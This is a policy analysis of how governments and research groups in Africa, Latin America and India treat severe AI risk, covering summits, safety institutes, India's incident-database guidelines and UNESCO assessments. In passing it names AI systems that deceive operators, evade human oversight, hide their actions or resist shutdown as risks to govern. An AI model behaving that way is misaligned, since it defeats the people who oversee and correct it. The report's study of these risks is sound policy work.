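On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to evaluate risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

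The strongest response from the regions so far came at the summit. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). She also argued that safety and inclusion belong together because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026, in Chinese). Other leaders tend to treat the two separately.

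Mottley's argument works if the new capacity includes people who can test models. The summit's Call to Action, as Xinhua describes it, urges more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of computer chips. A Caribbean university could use such a pool for safety work, such as checking whether a model deceives its operators, or for something unrelated, such as building a tourism chatbot. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's communications minister thought the summit had heeded the September call, though Finland's president had helped to launch that call. The wider region did not immediately follow Mottley's lead, and the eLAC2028 agenda, adopted in São Paulo nine days later, dealt only with development.

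### Safety institutes and scientific panels

The international network of AI safety institutes grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the European Union agreed to in May 2024. The ten did not include India or any African or Latin American country. Members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor safety incidents, according to a UK government press release.

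Kenya has since joined the network, although its institute is still a one-line proposal in an action plan. Kenya therefore probably has few test results to share, but it could gain a lot from other members' results. If another member found that a new model gave useful help with growing a pathogen, Kenya could hear about it before anyone in Nairobi had tested the model. Someone there would have to receive the warning and know which hospitals and laboratories to call. The IndiaAI Safety Institute represents India in the network, but it still doesn't seem to be fully established.

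Experts from these regions have found it easier to join scientific reviews. The six governments from these regions at the Seoul ministerial meeting endorsed further work on what became the International AI Safety Report. All six, along with Brazil, later had nominees on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. Nominees can challenge a draft and, perhaps more importantly, share its findings in their own countries.

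The UN's own scientific panel has 40 members from all regions, who serve as individuals rather than as government nominees. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. A week before the Geneva dialogue, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Every delegation in Geneva had access to that warning, so a government has little basis for claiming ignorance of the risk in anything it publishes after July 2026.

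### Conviction, diplomacy or the host's drafting

The table sets the strongest wording that each government has signed abroad beside the strongest in its main domestic text.

| Government | Abroad | At home |
|---|---|---|
| India | Seoul: models with a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | 2025 guidelines: AI agents could "cause disruptive loss of control" |
| Kenya | The same Seoul sentence | 2025 strategy: "AI development might outpace the ability to govern it effectively" |
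| Nigeria | The same Seoul sentence | 2024 draft strategy: "Existential Risks", as an entry in a list |
| Rwanda | The same Seoul sentence | 2023 policy: a general aim of mitigating risk |
| Chile | The same Seoul sentence | 2024 government bill: a tier for unacceptable risk |
| Mexico | The same Seoul sentence | Dozens of proposals in Congress, but no main text to quote |
| Brazil | Bletchley: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Bill 2338/2023: opacity that significantly hinders control or supervision |
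| South Africa | September 2026 call: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | 2024 framework: "robust cybersecurity protocols" |

India, Kenya, Rwanda and Chile signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi. The text they signed in 2023 warned of catastrophe, but the 2026 text did not. The change of host explains this better than a change of mind in all four governments, because the evidence of risk was much stronger by 2026. The host normally writes the first draft, and guests mostly argue over details. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to European delegations before the New Delhi summit, already had the final opening lines and a blank for the number of countries.

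Brazil hosted the BRICS summit in Rio, where President Lula said that AI "must not be a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). The leaders' statement has much the same theme, but Brazil may not have been the only influence on it. Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) traces the statement's principles to Beijing.

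Some governments signed early for diplomatic reasons. Kenya and Nigeria had no national AI strategy when they joined the Bletchley Declaration, as the news site Condia noted at the time, so their signatures could not have reflected a settled policy. Taking part in the talks was valuable in itself, and signing had no downside for them. Nigeria's final strategy cited the declaration two years later, which suggests that policy drafters can still take note of a declaration signed for diplomatic reasons.

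But international discussions often don't affect domestic plans. Nigeria published its draft strategy three months after the Seoul summit, Kenya its strategy after ten months and India its guidelines after seventeen. None of the three documents mentions biological weapons, which the countries' ministers had discussed at Seoul. These governments already accepted the subject as legitimate, so the most likely reason is that the officials who negotiate abroad and those who write domestic plans don't talk to each other enough, as seems to have happened with autonomous weapons in Latin America.

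Ramaphosa's speech is the best evidence of conviction, because it was his own, it included a proposal, and he gave it to a forum that had shown little interest in loss of control. He attributed the warnings to AI developers, so he may have been less sure of them than he sounded, but he repeated the commitment in writing a week later.

Ruto's motives are harder to determine. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research in the same month, days after the company named the country in a threat report. Ruto could easily have wanted both safer models and a good relationship with a company that makes them.

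Both presidents have asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment. Neither government had finished its next AI policy by July 2026, so either could show that its president meant it by writing that requirement into the policy.

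## Safety groups working with policymakers in the three regions

Of the three regions, India has the clearest case of a research group shaping official AI policy. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee that wrote India's AI governance guidelines, also heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The guidelines include CeRAI's plan for a national database of AI incidents, but not the compulsory reporting or penalties it proposed. In Africa and Latin America, groups concerned with severe AI risk have met, trained and written to officials, but there is much less evidence that they changed an official text.

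To show that it influenced policy, a safety group needs evidence that an official text became closer to its proposal after the group made it, and a link between the two, such as a citation or a shared author. A group that spent an hour on a panel with a minister can truthfully say it "engaged policymakers", but that alone isn't evidence that it changed policy.

### Who the groups are

The ILINA Program trains Africans in AI safety and supports their research. Grace Chege, an ILINA junior research scholar, represented Africa at an AI safety event in February 2025, according to a transcript from the American think tank Brookings (2025). AI Safety South Africa builds local expertise and researches evaluations, which test what AI models can do. In February 2026, it helped run a panel on what safe AI means for Africa, and the speakers included Kenya's special envoy on technology (Digital Watch's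 *Toward Collective Action* (2026)).

The African agenda for AI safety, by Segun and colleagues, lists seven of its 25 authors as working at the Global Center on AI Governance. The centre runs online courses and surveys, and one survey found that 75% of South Africans know very little about AI. Another co-author, Joanna Wiaterek, works at the Equiano Institute.

CeRAI works on much more than severe risk. It launched the incident paper alongside a study of how apps manage India's delivery riders and drivers, according to CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance*. The guidelines' endnotes cite the American organisation RAND on loss of control, but do not cite the newer Indian groups that specialise in catastrophic AI risk.

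The main Latin American group is the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), or Global Catastrophic Risks Observatory. It started in February 2023 to help Spanish-speaking countries manage dangers such as pandemics, the collapse of food supplies and advanced AI, according to *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023).

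| Organisation | Main work on AI | Recent dated sign of activity |
|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | Training and research on AI safety | February 2025 |
| AI Safety South Africa | Local expertise and evaluations | February 2026 |
| Global Center on AI Governance | Research, surveys and courses | February 2026 |
| Equiano Institute | Research on African safety capacity | May 2025 |
| CeRAI | Research on responsible AI | October 2025 |
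| ORCG | Policy research on advanced AI | End of 2024, with AI funding through 2025 |

These dates don't confirm that any of the six groups was still active in late 2026. CeRAI almost certainly was, because it belongs to a large public university. ORCG is less certain because its AI funding was due to run out. ILINA and Equiano are also less certain, though a small group can work for a year without leaving a dated public record.

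### From CeRAI's paper to India's guidelines

The most direct way to influence an official text is to sit on the committee that drafts it, because members can propose wording and defend it against objections. Ravindran did this twice. In January 2025, the subcommittee he headed proposed an AI incident database to learn the "actual incidence of AI-related risks in India" (Hindustan Times, 2025). He then chaired the committee that wrote the final version.

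Between the two versions, he and Geetha Raju, a policy analyst at CeRAI, worked out how a database could operate. The main proposals of Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, fared as follows:

| Subject | CeRAI's paper, October 2025 | India's guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | National database that can query local ones | Kept |
| Who runs it | Independent ombudsman | No ombudsman; regulators and other authorised bodies may run local databases |
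| Company reporting | Compulsory for high-risk public systems and for organisations that use AI in daily operations | Encouraged |
| Consequences | Regulators could impose fines or shut a system down | Reporting "without the threat of penalties" |
| Complaints | To the organisation first, then to a national body | To the organisation; kept separate from the database |
| Government systems | Public register of AI that the state uses | No equivalent |

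The paper and the guidelines describe the database's structure in very similar words. Raju and Ravindran wanted a national database able to "query and aggregate data from subordinate local or regional databases", and MeitY's committee wanted one able to "query and collect data from smaller, local databases". An endnote in the guidelines cites the paper, dated August 2025, as "publication awaited", so the committee had access to the research before the public did.

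This influence is documented, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the paper. The January draft already included the idea of a database. The same man led both the committee and CeRAI, and a different chair might have ignored the paper. Because the two groups were writing in the same months under him, the federated design could have started in either document.

Like Ravindran, committee member Avinash Agarwal, a telecommunications official, had a research interest in the subject. The guidelines also cite *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), in which Agarwal and Manisha Nene identified nine gaps in how existing databases record AI incidents. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* reports that the government was separately preparing rules for reporting AI failures in telecoms, power and energy. Given this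 official interest, India would probably have planned a database even without CeRAI.

The committee dropped the proposals that would have imposed requirements on companies. Raju and Ravindran had wanted an ombudsman because AI incidents had no equivalent of CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team. The committee chose to use CERT-In's reporting system instead. This is cheaper and quicker than creating a new institution, but CERT-In's cybersecurity rules may not cover an AI agent that escapes human control.

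Removing penalties gives companies less reason to hide failures, but if reporting is voluntary they can still hide them, and they have the most reason to hide the worst ones. A compromise would have been to make reporting compulsory and penalize companies for not reporting a failure rather than for the failure itself.

CeRAI had also published research that supported the softer approach. Its *Making AI Self-Regulation Work in India* introduces a paper by Amlan Mohanty, another committee member, on how voluntary measures could reduce AI risks. The guidelines cite that paper twice and recommend voluntary measures, with incentives for companies that adopt them. CeRAI's research thus supported both mandatory and voluntary measures, and the committee chose the voluntary ones, which suited its preference for light rules.

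The committee left out the category of "AI hazard", which Raju and Ravindran define as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The category would cover near misses, and without it only the committee's glossary definition of an incident would do so. This omission is less noticed, but it may matter more for loss of control.

A sector regulator may still make reporting compulsory. In October 2026 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India proposed that mobile companies report serious AI failures to it and be responsible for the AI they use, including systems they buy (Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026)). This is close to what CeRAI wanted, but the regulator could easily have had the idea without reading the paper.

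### Consultation responses in India and Kenya

Because anyone can respond, public consultation is the most open way to influence policy and usually the one where influence is hardest to trace. A ministry publishes a draft, groups send comments by a deadline, and officials decide which to use. Unless the ministry explains its decisions, a group whose suggestion appears in the final text can't tell whether its own comments were the reason.

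In the Indian consultation of early 2025, Dhirubhai Ambani University and RegHorizon (2025), an Indian law school and a Swiss organisation, jointly objected that the draft guidelines adopted standards set by the Global North. The final guidelines call for a risk framework specific to India, which is consistent with that objection, but they take their main definition of an AI incident from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The submission may have had a little influence, but nobody can separate it from that of the other submissions.

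Indian groups should get another chance to influence policy when the ministry publishes its delayed paper on a possible AI law. A group that wants compulsory reporting or a duty to keep AI agents under control could submit draft clauses, which would at least make any influence easy to trace.

In Kenya, the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA) commented on the government's draft AI policy in August 2026. It called for closer alignment with regional and international frameworks and stronger protection for human rights, according to *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* (Kambua, 2026). Its advice on foreign standards was nearly the opposite of what Dhirubhai Ambani University and RegHorizon told the Indian ministry. Only a comparison with the adopted policy will show whether CIPESA's advice had an effect.

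Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a think tank, may have more influence because she serves on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) questions the assumption that countries already agree on what safety means. She will probably tell the committee about harms that international tests overlook. Her presence doesn't ensure that anyone will raise biological weapons or AI systems that resist shutdown, which Kenya's 2025 strategy left out.

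### An African proposal followed to the African Union

In the African Union, safety groups' proposals were followed by an official text. In May 2025, a month after African governments promised an Africa AI Council, Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo published a Brookings brief, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, advising the future council on how to build safety capacity. They counted skilled researchers, platforms for evaluating models and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as part of that capacity. Segun and colleagues then proposed an African AI Safety Institute.

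In April 2026 the African Union's Peace and Security Council asked officials only to explore a centre of excellence for AI in general, so its text did not include the researchers' wording.

The researchers published their proposals for a wide audience, and the brief was meant for a different council, so it would be unfair to call this a rejection. A promise in 2026 of a centre for AI safety and security would also have been hard to credit to them, because the Union's own strategy had proposed one in July 2024, before either publication.

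Groups could also contribute through the UN. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue*, available on the Global Center's website, followed consultations with African experts and institutions. So many others sent input to the July 2026 meeting in Geneva that its themes can't be credited to one African submission.

### Training, advice and panels

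Training is a slower way to influence policy, since it relies on some of the officials who learn about a risk later writing a tender, speech or clause that reflects it, which they may or may not do. Qhala Trust has taught masterclasses on AI governance to policymakers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Its brief based on those classes concentrates on inequality, exclusion, opaque decisions and intrusive uses of data, so it would prepare an official better for a biased welfare algorithm than for an AI agent that hides its actions.

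Universities also advise governments directly. The University of Cape Town's *Policy & Governance Work* lists rapid research for African governments and support for African delegations in international talks. Such work can be very important because a small delegation may have nobody else to explain a technical clause at short notice. There is rarely public evidence of it because ministries seldom say who wrote their briefing notes.

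Officials can also steer the discussion towards other risks, as happened at the February 2026 panel. Kenya's technology envoy accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI, but he argued that the real existential threats to Africa were immediate ones, to democracy, social harmony and human agency. According to Digital Watch's summary, other speakers kept returning to this view. Seven months later, Kenya's president signed the call to keep frontier models under human control. The groups on the panel would presumably have welcomed his signature, but nothing said at the panel explains why he signed.

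The speakers gave practical advice that would reduce severe risk, though they did not mention that risk. They wanted governments to include safety benchmarks in procurement, avoid relying on a single supplier, and keep alternatives that work without AI. A hospital with paper records and a second supplier could keep treating patients if its AI system failed or its operators had to switch it off. Okolo also pointed out that searching existing incident databases for "Africa" returns material on African Americans. Without local records, an African official who asks for money to prevent AI accidents has little evidence to show the finance ministry.

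### Latin America

ORCG's clearest success with an official body in the region was a chapter it wrote on extreme food catastrophes. According to ORCG's review of 2023, the Information and Risk Scenarios Commission, a technical commission, included the chapter in its work manual. This is strong evidence of influence because the commission adopted the group's own text. Although the subject was far from AI, the case shows that a small organisation can get a strange and frightening scenario into official planning if it supplies a usable chapter.

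ORCG's work on AI has mostly focused on Europe. In 2024 it took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act* it welcomes the new European AI Office and offers to support it. Since Chile's bill borrows the EU's risk tiers, work in Brussels could indirectly influence Latin America, though contact with legislators in Santiago or Bogotá would be more direct.

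According to ORCG's review of 2024, the group had contact with the social security institute and two universities in Mexico, and former president Ernesto Zedillo wrote the prologue to its report on Latin America and catastrophic risks. A Colombian newspaper interviewed ORCG's director. These contacts give the group access and some credibility, but they are not evidence that either country changed its AI policy documents.

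*Situación global de las orientaciones y normativas para una IA segura* (Casanueva Ojeda, 2025) goes further on severe risk than any Chilean government text discussed here. Casanueva, who teaches at the University of Chile, relays a UN expert group's warnings that highly capable AI could escape human supervision or help create chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He proposes risk thresholds, international certification and a UN observatory. His paper is aimed at the international debate, and it came out after the government had sent its AI bill to Congress.

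Legislative advocacy on AI is most active in Brazil. Witnesses at hearings give evidence and often submit proposed wording, the rapporteur decides what to include in his report, and the deputies vote. Digital rights groups have used this process well, though they focus mainly on discrimination, surveillance and work. One coalition asked legislators to remove the intent requirement from the ban on manipulative AI, but the Chamber's rapporteur has yet to publish his version of the bill.

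The request that most clearly changed the Brazilian text came from the national industry confederation, which asked for worker protections to be removed. An industry confederation can offer a rapporteur votes and less political opposition, which a research group usually can't.

RiesgosIA.org, a website launched in February 2026, is aimed at the public rather than policymakers. It maps 118 types of AI risk in Spanish and English and had received more than 6,000 visits from 56 countries, according to Barchart's *New periodic table of AI risks organizes 118 artificial intelligence threats*. A legislator's adviser could learn a lot from it in an afternoon, but the visit count doesn't show who read the site or what they did next.

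### Who pays, and who sets the agenda

Published figures on staff and budgets are scarce. Seven people signed ORCG's review of 2023, which suggests a small team. According to ORCG's account of 2024, Longview Philanthropy supported the group's work on the EU's AI Act, and Open Philanthropy paid for an AI Risk Explorer. The account doesn't include the amounts. Both funders are foreign and have a strong interest in catastrophic risk.

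Such funding may lead a group to study what a foundation in London or San Francisco cares about and then present it to ministers as a local priority. ORCG's finances give this worry some support. Its AI projects had funding through 2025, but it warned that other areas, including pandemics and food, lacked resources. ORCG had the most to offer Latin American governments in those areas, and food was the one area where an official body had used its work.

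ORCG argues in its theory of change that most global catastrophes can start anywhere and no country can protect all of humanity, so every country has to be ready to protect its own people (ORCG). This is a good argument for working on these risks in Latin America, whoever funds the work. It doesn't explain why AI should come before food, which is the choice a funder is most likely to affect.

African groups can point out that a foundation interested only in runaway AI would be unlikely to commission work like theirs. Segun and colleagues, for example, warn about American and Chinese technology companies and write mostly about elections, jobs, languages and surveillance. However, one of the paper's 25 authors works at the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, and a development funder might favour those topics. Foreign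 funding could therefore draw African research away from catastrophic risk as easily as towards it.

Groups could address much of this concern by publishing the source, amount and purpose of their grants alongside their submissions to governments. Officials could then see who paid for the advice, though they would still have to judge whether it was right.

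## Why severe risk gets little space, and whether that matters

Foreign foundations pay for some of the safety groups' work, and foreign partners help governments write their AI plans. UNESCO has the widest reach of these partners, and its standard questionnaire has no question about loss of control or biological weapons. Its influence helps explain why so many texts share an ethical vocabulary. It can't fully explain why severe risk gets little space, because India worked through the same questionnaire and still wrote about loss of control. The evidence fits better with officials believing that present harms deserve more of their time.

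### Safety as something to afford later

Iluobe and Selvan consider the idea that AI safety is a luxury good, which governments want only once they have met basic needs. Those needs are real. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), which analysed 99 African Union documents and statements from 2017 to 2024, reports that about 590 million Africans lack electricity.

But the African Union planned for AI despite gaps in electricity supply, and Turobov finds that it treated missing infrastructure as a reason to act. It also wrote a space strategy with long-range plans for satellites, so it could have found time to write a page on loss of control.

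Poverty doesn't stop a government from writing about AI risk. Nigeria is much poorer per head than Egypt, yet Iluobe and Selvan rate Nigeria's strategy high for safety and Egypt's low, the opposite of what we would expect if safety were a luxury for richer governments. Their ratings are too broad to support a stronger conclusion.

They have two objections of their own. The first is that disinformation, surveillance misuse and job losses are already happening, so governments can't put off spending on safety. That is true of those harms, but loss of control still looks distant and uncertain to a finance ministry. The second is that politics shapes the supposed trade-off between safety and growth, partly because large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritise. Nigeria's long list of contributors from Huawei, Meta and Microsoft is consistent with this, though it doesn't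 show what any of them asked for.

Lack of money explains why governments don't act on severe AI risk better than it explains why their strategies don't mention it. Writing a sentence about runaway AI costs nothing, while a testing team needs salaries and computers. India's guidelines describe loss of control but make nobody responsible for preventing it, which is roughly what we would expect from a government short of money.

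### Leaving it to the countries that host the developers

Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, according to a figure that Iluobe and Selvan cite. A minister there could reasonably conclude that the countries that build these models should keep them safe.

There is little evidence that ministers think frontier safety is a job for Washington and Beijing. A government that held this view could easily ask them to act, so it would have good reason to put the view in writing. India's guidelines contain no request for foreign developers' test results on loss of control. In Seoul, six governments from these regions accepted a role in managing models developed elsewhere, which is close to the opposite view. Officials may still assume in their daily work that frontier safety is someone else's job, but they have rarely said so in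 public.

### UNESCO, CAF and other drafting partners

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a questionnaire for finding out how prepared a country is to follow UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO (2025) reported that more than 70 countries were using it. The process has three main stages:

1. UNESCO secures political support and helps set up a national team from ministries, universities, civil society and business.
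2. The team, often with a local consultant, answers questions on law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and infrastructure.
3. UNESCO and the government produce a country report, with a roadmap of the laws and institutions to build.

The UNESCO readiness assessment has more than 200 indicators, according to Marcasur's *Guatemala outlines AI governance priorities in UNESCO readiness assessment*. Assessors record whether the national AI strategy has an ethical component, refers to human rights and includes a budget. They check whether people can get redress for harm from AI and whether the country has rules for taking down disinformation. They also count "Kaggle grandmasters", people who hold the top rank on a website for data science competitions.

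UNESCO's questionnaire has no questions about frontier models, weapons, AI systems that people can't stop, or plans for an AI emergency. One question is whether regulators or courts can demand information about how an AI system works, a power that would also be useful in dealing with a frontier model. The closest the questionnaire comes to loss of control is a footnote on technical standards, which lists a working group on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems.

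The assessment's influence is clearest in Chile. Chile was the first country to finish it, and its updated national AI policy of May 2024 included every recommendation, according to Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial's *RAM Methodology*. The government also used the findings in the AI bill it sent to Congress that month. The main recommendations concerned data protection, cybersecurity, local strategies, culture, the environment, infrastructure and retraining, and none of them required the government to consider catastrophic risk.

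Namibia's assessment came before the country had an AI strategy. International Science Council (2026) reports that Namibia still had no strategy in February 2026, and CIPIT's *National AI Strategies for AI Governance* describes the assessment as the foundation for one. Subjects missing from the questionnaire could therefore also be missing from the strategy's first draft.

UNESCO's AI readiness assessments are voluntary. Guatemala's vice-presidency requested its assessment, according to UNESCO's *Reporte del Estadio de Preparacion para la Inteligencia Artificial Guatemala* (2026). But outside donors pay for much of the work. By UNESCO's account, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has funded or is funding assessments in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Commission in 18. Japan's projects concentrate on Africa and small island states, and give particular attention to gender inequality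 and discrimination.

UNESCO's main partner in Latin America is the development bank CAF. In May 2022 the two agreed to put the Recommendation into practice there and to support a regional council of governments, according to CAF (2022). In October 2023, ministers meeting in Santiago made creating such a council a goal.

CAF also worked on the OECD's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, a review intended to help the region's governments use AI in their own services. The subject suits a development bank, but it draws attention to how officials use AI rather than to what developers abroad might release. CAF's *AI, a tool for transformation* (2025) lists the risks as wider digital gaps, job losses, models that work mainly in English, and energy use. CAF's digital director, Mauricio Agudelo, advises governments to set up a governance structure and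 a policy, then work on infrastructure, research, talent and adoption by companies. A government that followed this advice would end up with an agenda much like the Montevideo roadmap.

CAF (2021) says it has helped Colombia with AI policy since 2019. UNDP, the UN's development agency, had completed 26 national assessments by July 2026, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). German aid supported Clavijo's *Guía de implementación de proyectos de inteligencia artificial en el sector público*, a guide to public-sector AI projects. The OECD is leading work on a policy toolkit, with workshops in Latin America and Africa, according to the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB).

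The table compares some of the wording. The phrases for Egypt, El Salvador and India come from Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*, Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* and CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*.

| Text or assessment | Wording |
|---|---|
| UNESCO's questionnaire | "ethical design, development and use" |
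| Egypt's assessment | "responsible, human-centred" |
| El Salvador's assessment | "ethical, inclusive and sustainable" |
| India's assessment | "ethical and human-centred" |
| OECD and CAF review | "strategic and trustworthy" |
| *Declaración de Santiago* | "seguro, ético y responsable" |
| *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* | "ética, segura y responsable" |
| Kigali declaration | "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive" |

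"Ethical" or its Spanish equivalent appears in six of the eight. The words are too common to prove copying. UNESCO's member states also adopted the Recommendation themselves, so some may be repeating what they had already agreed to.

### Doubt, or a sense of distraction

Officials in these regions seldom publicly deny that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the idea of extremely powerful AI isn't new to them. According to Turobov, a 2017 African Union text called AI "the last invention of humanity", and another from that year presented the prospect of artificial general intelligence as a way to integrate industries. The phrase echoes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The Union repeated the claim without that condition, and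 its later texts moved on to farming, health and schools.

There is more evidence that officials see the subject as a distraction. Kenya's technology envoy called Africa's immediate threats the real existential ones, and Iluobe and Selvan quote Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as saying "Our slumber worries me more than AI". They also give a practical reason why near-term harms get more attention. Disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims, fit existing laws and create political pressure, and deepfakes often hurt politicians directly, whereas a runaway AI agent has no such victims yet and no ministry is obviously responsible for it.

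### India and Morocco as tests

| Explanation | India | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Safety can wait until the country is richer | Covered loss of control despite widespread poverty, but assigned no one to it | Sounds more cautious than South Africa, which is richer per head |
| Host countries should deal with it | Has few model developers, but still covered the risk | Has no frontier developer, but still warns about AI |
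| Drafting partners leave it out | Did UNESCO's assessment, and its guidelines cover the risk anyway | Did the same assessment as Senegal, but sounds far more cautious |
| Present harms matter more | Tells regulators to put "real and present harm" first | Its foreign minister stressed manipulation and hate speech |

The last explanation is the only one that fits both countries well. India is a weaker test of UNESCO's influence than it looks, because the assessment came out three months after the guidelines, too late for the drafters to follow its findings. India's case does show that a government can work with UNESCO without limiting itself to UNESCO's subjects. The drafters had also read a RAND report on loss-of-control emergencies, which they cite in their endnotes, and it probably influenced the guidelines more than India's wealth or partners did.

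According to UNESCO, Morocco, Senegal, Chile and Brazil were the four countries in one early project. The study of African texts rates Morocco's strategy high for safety and Senegal's low, so the questionnaire doesn't determine how much a government worries about AI risks. It may influence which risks it worries about, since it covers manipulation and hate speech.

### The technical case that these countries matter

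In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), all then at the ILINA Program, argue that researchers have been wrong to treat the Global South as marginal to catastrophic AI risk. They focus on AI that outperforms the best humans at high-level tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands its strategic position. They give three technical reasons why countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether a misaligned system of this kind appears.

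One reason the omission might matter is that developers might train frontier models in these countries. India had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, and the best of them, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Developers also rent computing power in data centres, and they can train a model far from its users. Only about 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide were then large enough to house an AI supercomputer, so a country with several of them would matter. Abungu and colleagues want such countries to require reports of large training runs, inspect data centres at random and pause training if a model shows dangerous abilities.

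This argument has become somewhat stronger. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India, with a gigawatt-scale data centre. But a large data centre may only run models for customers, and the companies that own it can still do their most sensitive training in the United States. Abungu and colleagues also thought India was unlikely to lose access to the best chips. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to India and most other countries, though the next administration withdrew it that May. A host country's leverage therefore depends partly on US government decisions.

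Another reason concerns human feedback. Developers improve a model's behaviour by having people compare its answers, then training it to produce the kind those people prefer. Companies such as Sama employed workers in Kenya, Uganda and India on related labelling tasks, paying about $13 to $16 a day in Kenya. Abungu and colleagues suggest higher minimum wages, more psychological support and higher taxes on the industry, which would also make highly capable AI more expensive to build. They concede that leading companies might simply pay the extra cost.

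Better pay is worth having for its own sake, but it could backfire as a safety measure. The same paper describes human feedback as arguably the best method then known for aligning models, so making it more expensive might lead developers to use less of it. The leverage has also shrunk because developers now use more feedback from AI systems and train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The paper predicted the first of these changes, but also that people would keep a major role.

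The remaining technical reason is that someone could modify an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Cheap fine-tuning methods let a small team change a model's behaviour without training one from scratch. India had many people who could do this, and accounted for 24.2% of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in one 2022 index. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that early imitations of leading models often copied their style more than their abilities.

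This reason has held up best over time. In 2023 Meta was the main example of an open-weight developer, but by late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed ones. A team in Bengaluru or Lagos can start from a very capable model, and no American regulator controls its access. But teams almost anywhere else can do the same, which makes any one country's rules less effective.

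### The strategic case, and UN votes since

The strategic reason is that developing countries have often changed international rules. Abungu and colleagues give several examples:

- Non-aligned states pushed for a fairer review process under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- India helped to write different duties for rich and poor countries into the 2015 Paris climate agreement.
- South Africa led a campaign that put public health ahead of drug patents, and trade ministers accepted much of it in Doha in 2001.

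The paper raises the concern that if these countries decided highly capable AI was essential to their development, their governments might support weak international rules, relax data protection and keep labour standards low to attract developers. It recommends including these countries in negotiations early and making sure their officials understand the risks.

In Paris and Doha, developing countries mainly won more freedom for themselves. Persuading powerful states to accept tighter limits is harder, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons. These precedents are therefore better evidence that developing countries could weaken an AI agreement than that they could strengthen one.

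These governments have a mixed record at the UN. RealKM's *AI resources update* (2026) notes that Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations that set the terms for the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members the UN appointed in February 2026. According to Turobov, the African Union has called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. That goes further than its Peace and Security Council did. But India was one of only four countries to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on such weapons, in December 2023. India matters to these negotiations, but it may not support stricter rules.

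The presidents of South Africa and Kenya have since asked for mandatory testing of frontier models, which is close to the outcome hoped for in the 2023 paper. But before the Geneva dialogue, governments expressed a preference for capacity-building, which is closer to the outcome feared in the paper.

### The case for leaving severe risk out

The case against giving severe risk more space starts with a shortage of staff. Most African countries have no AI strategy, and those that do may have only a handful of officials to carry it out. IDB's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* cites a diagnosis of Latin America as "mucho plan y poca acción" (a lot of plan and little action). Adding a paragraph on loss of control could widen that gap, because someone would have to report on it every year while the data protection office remained understaffed.

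The usual reply, that an addition can be small and use existing bodies, is convincing only if the new task also helps with problems the ministry already has. Advocates of every other cause can make the same offer, and twenty small additions would overwhelm a small ministry.

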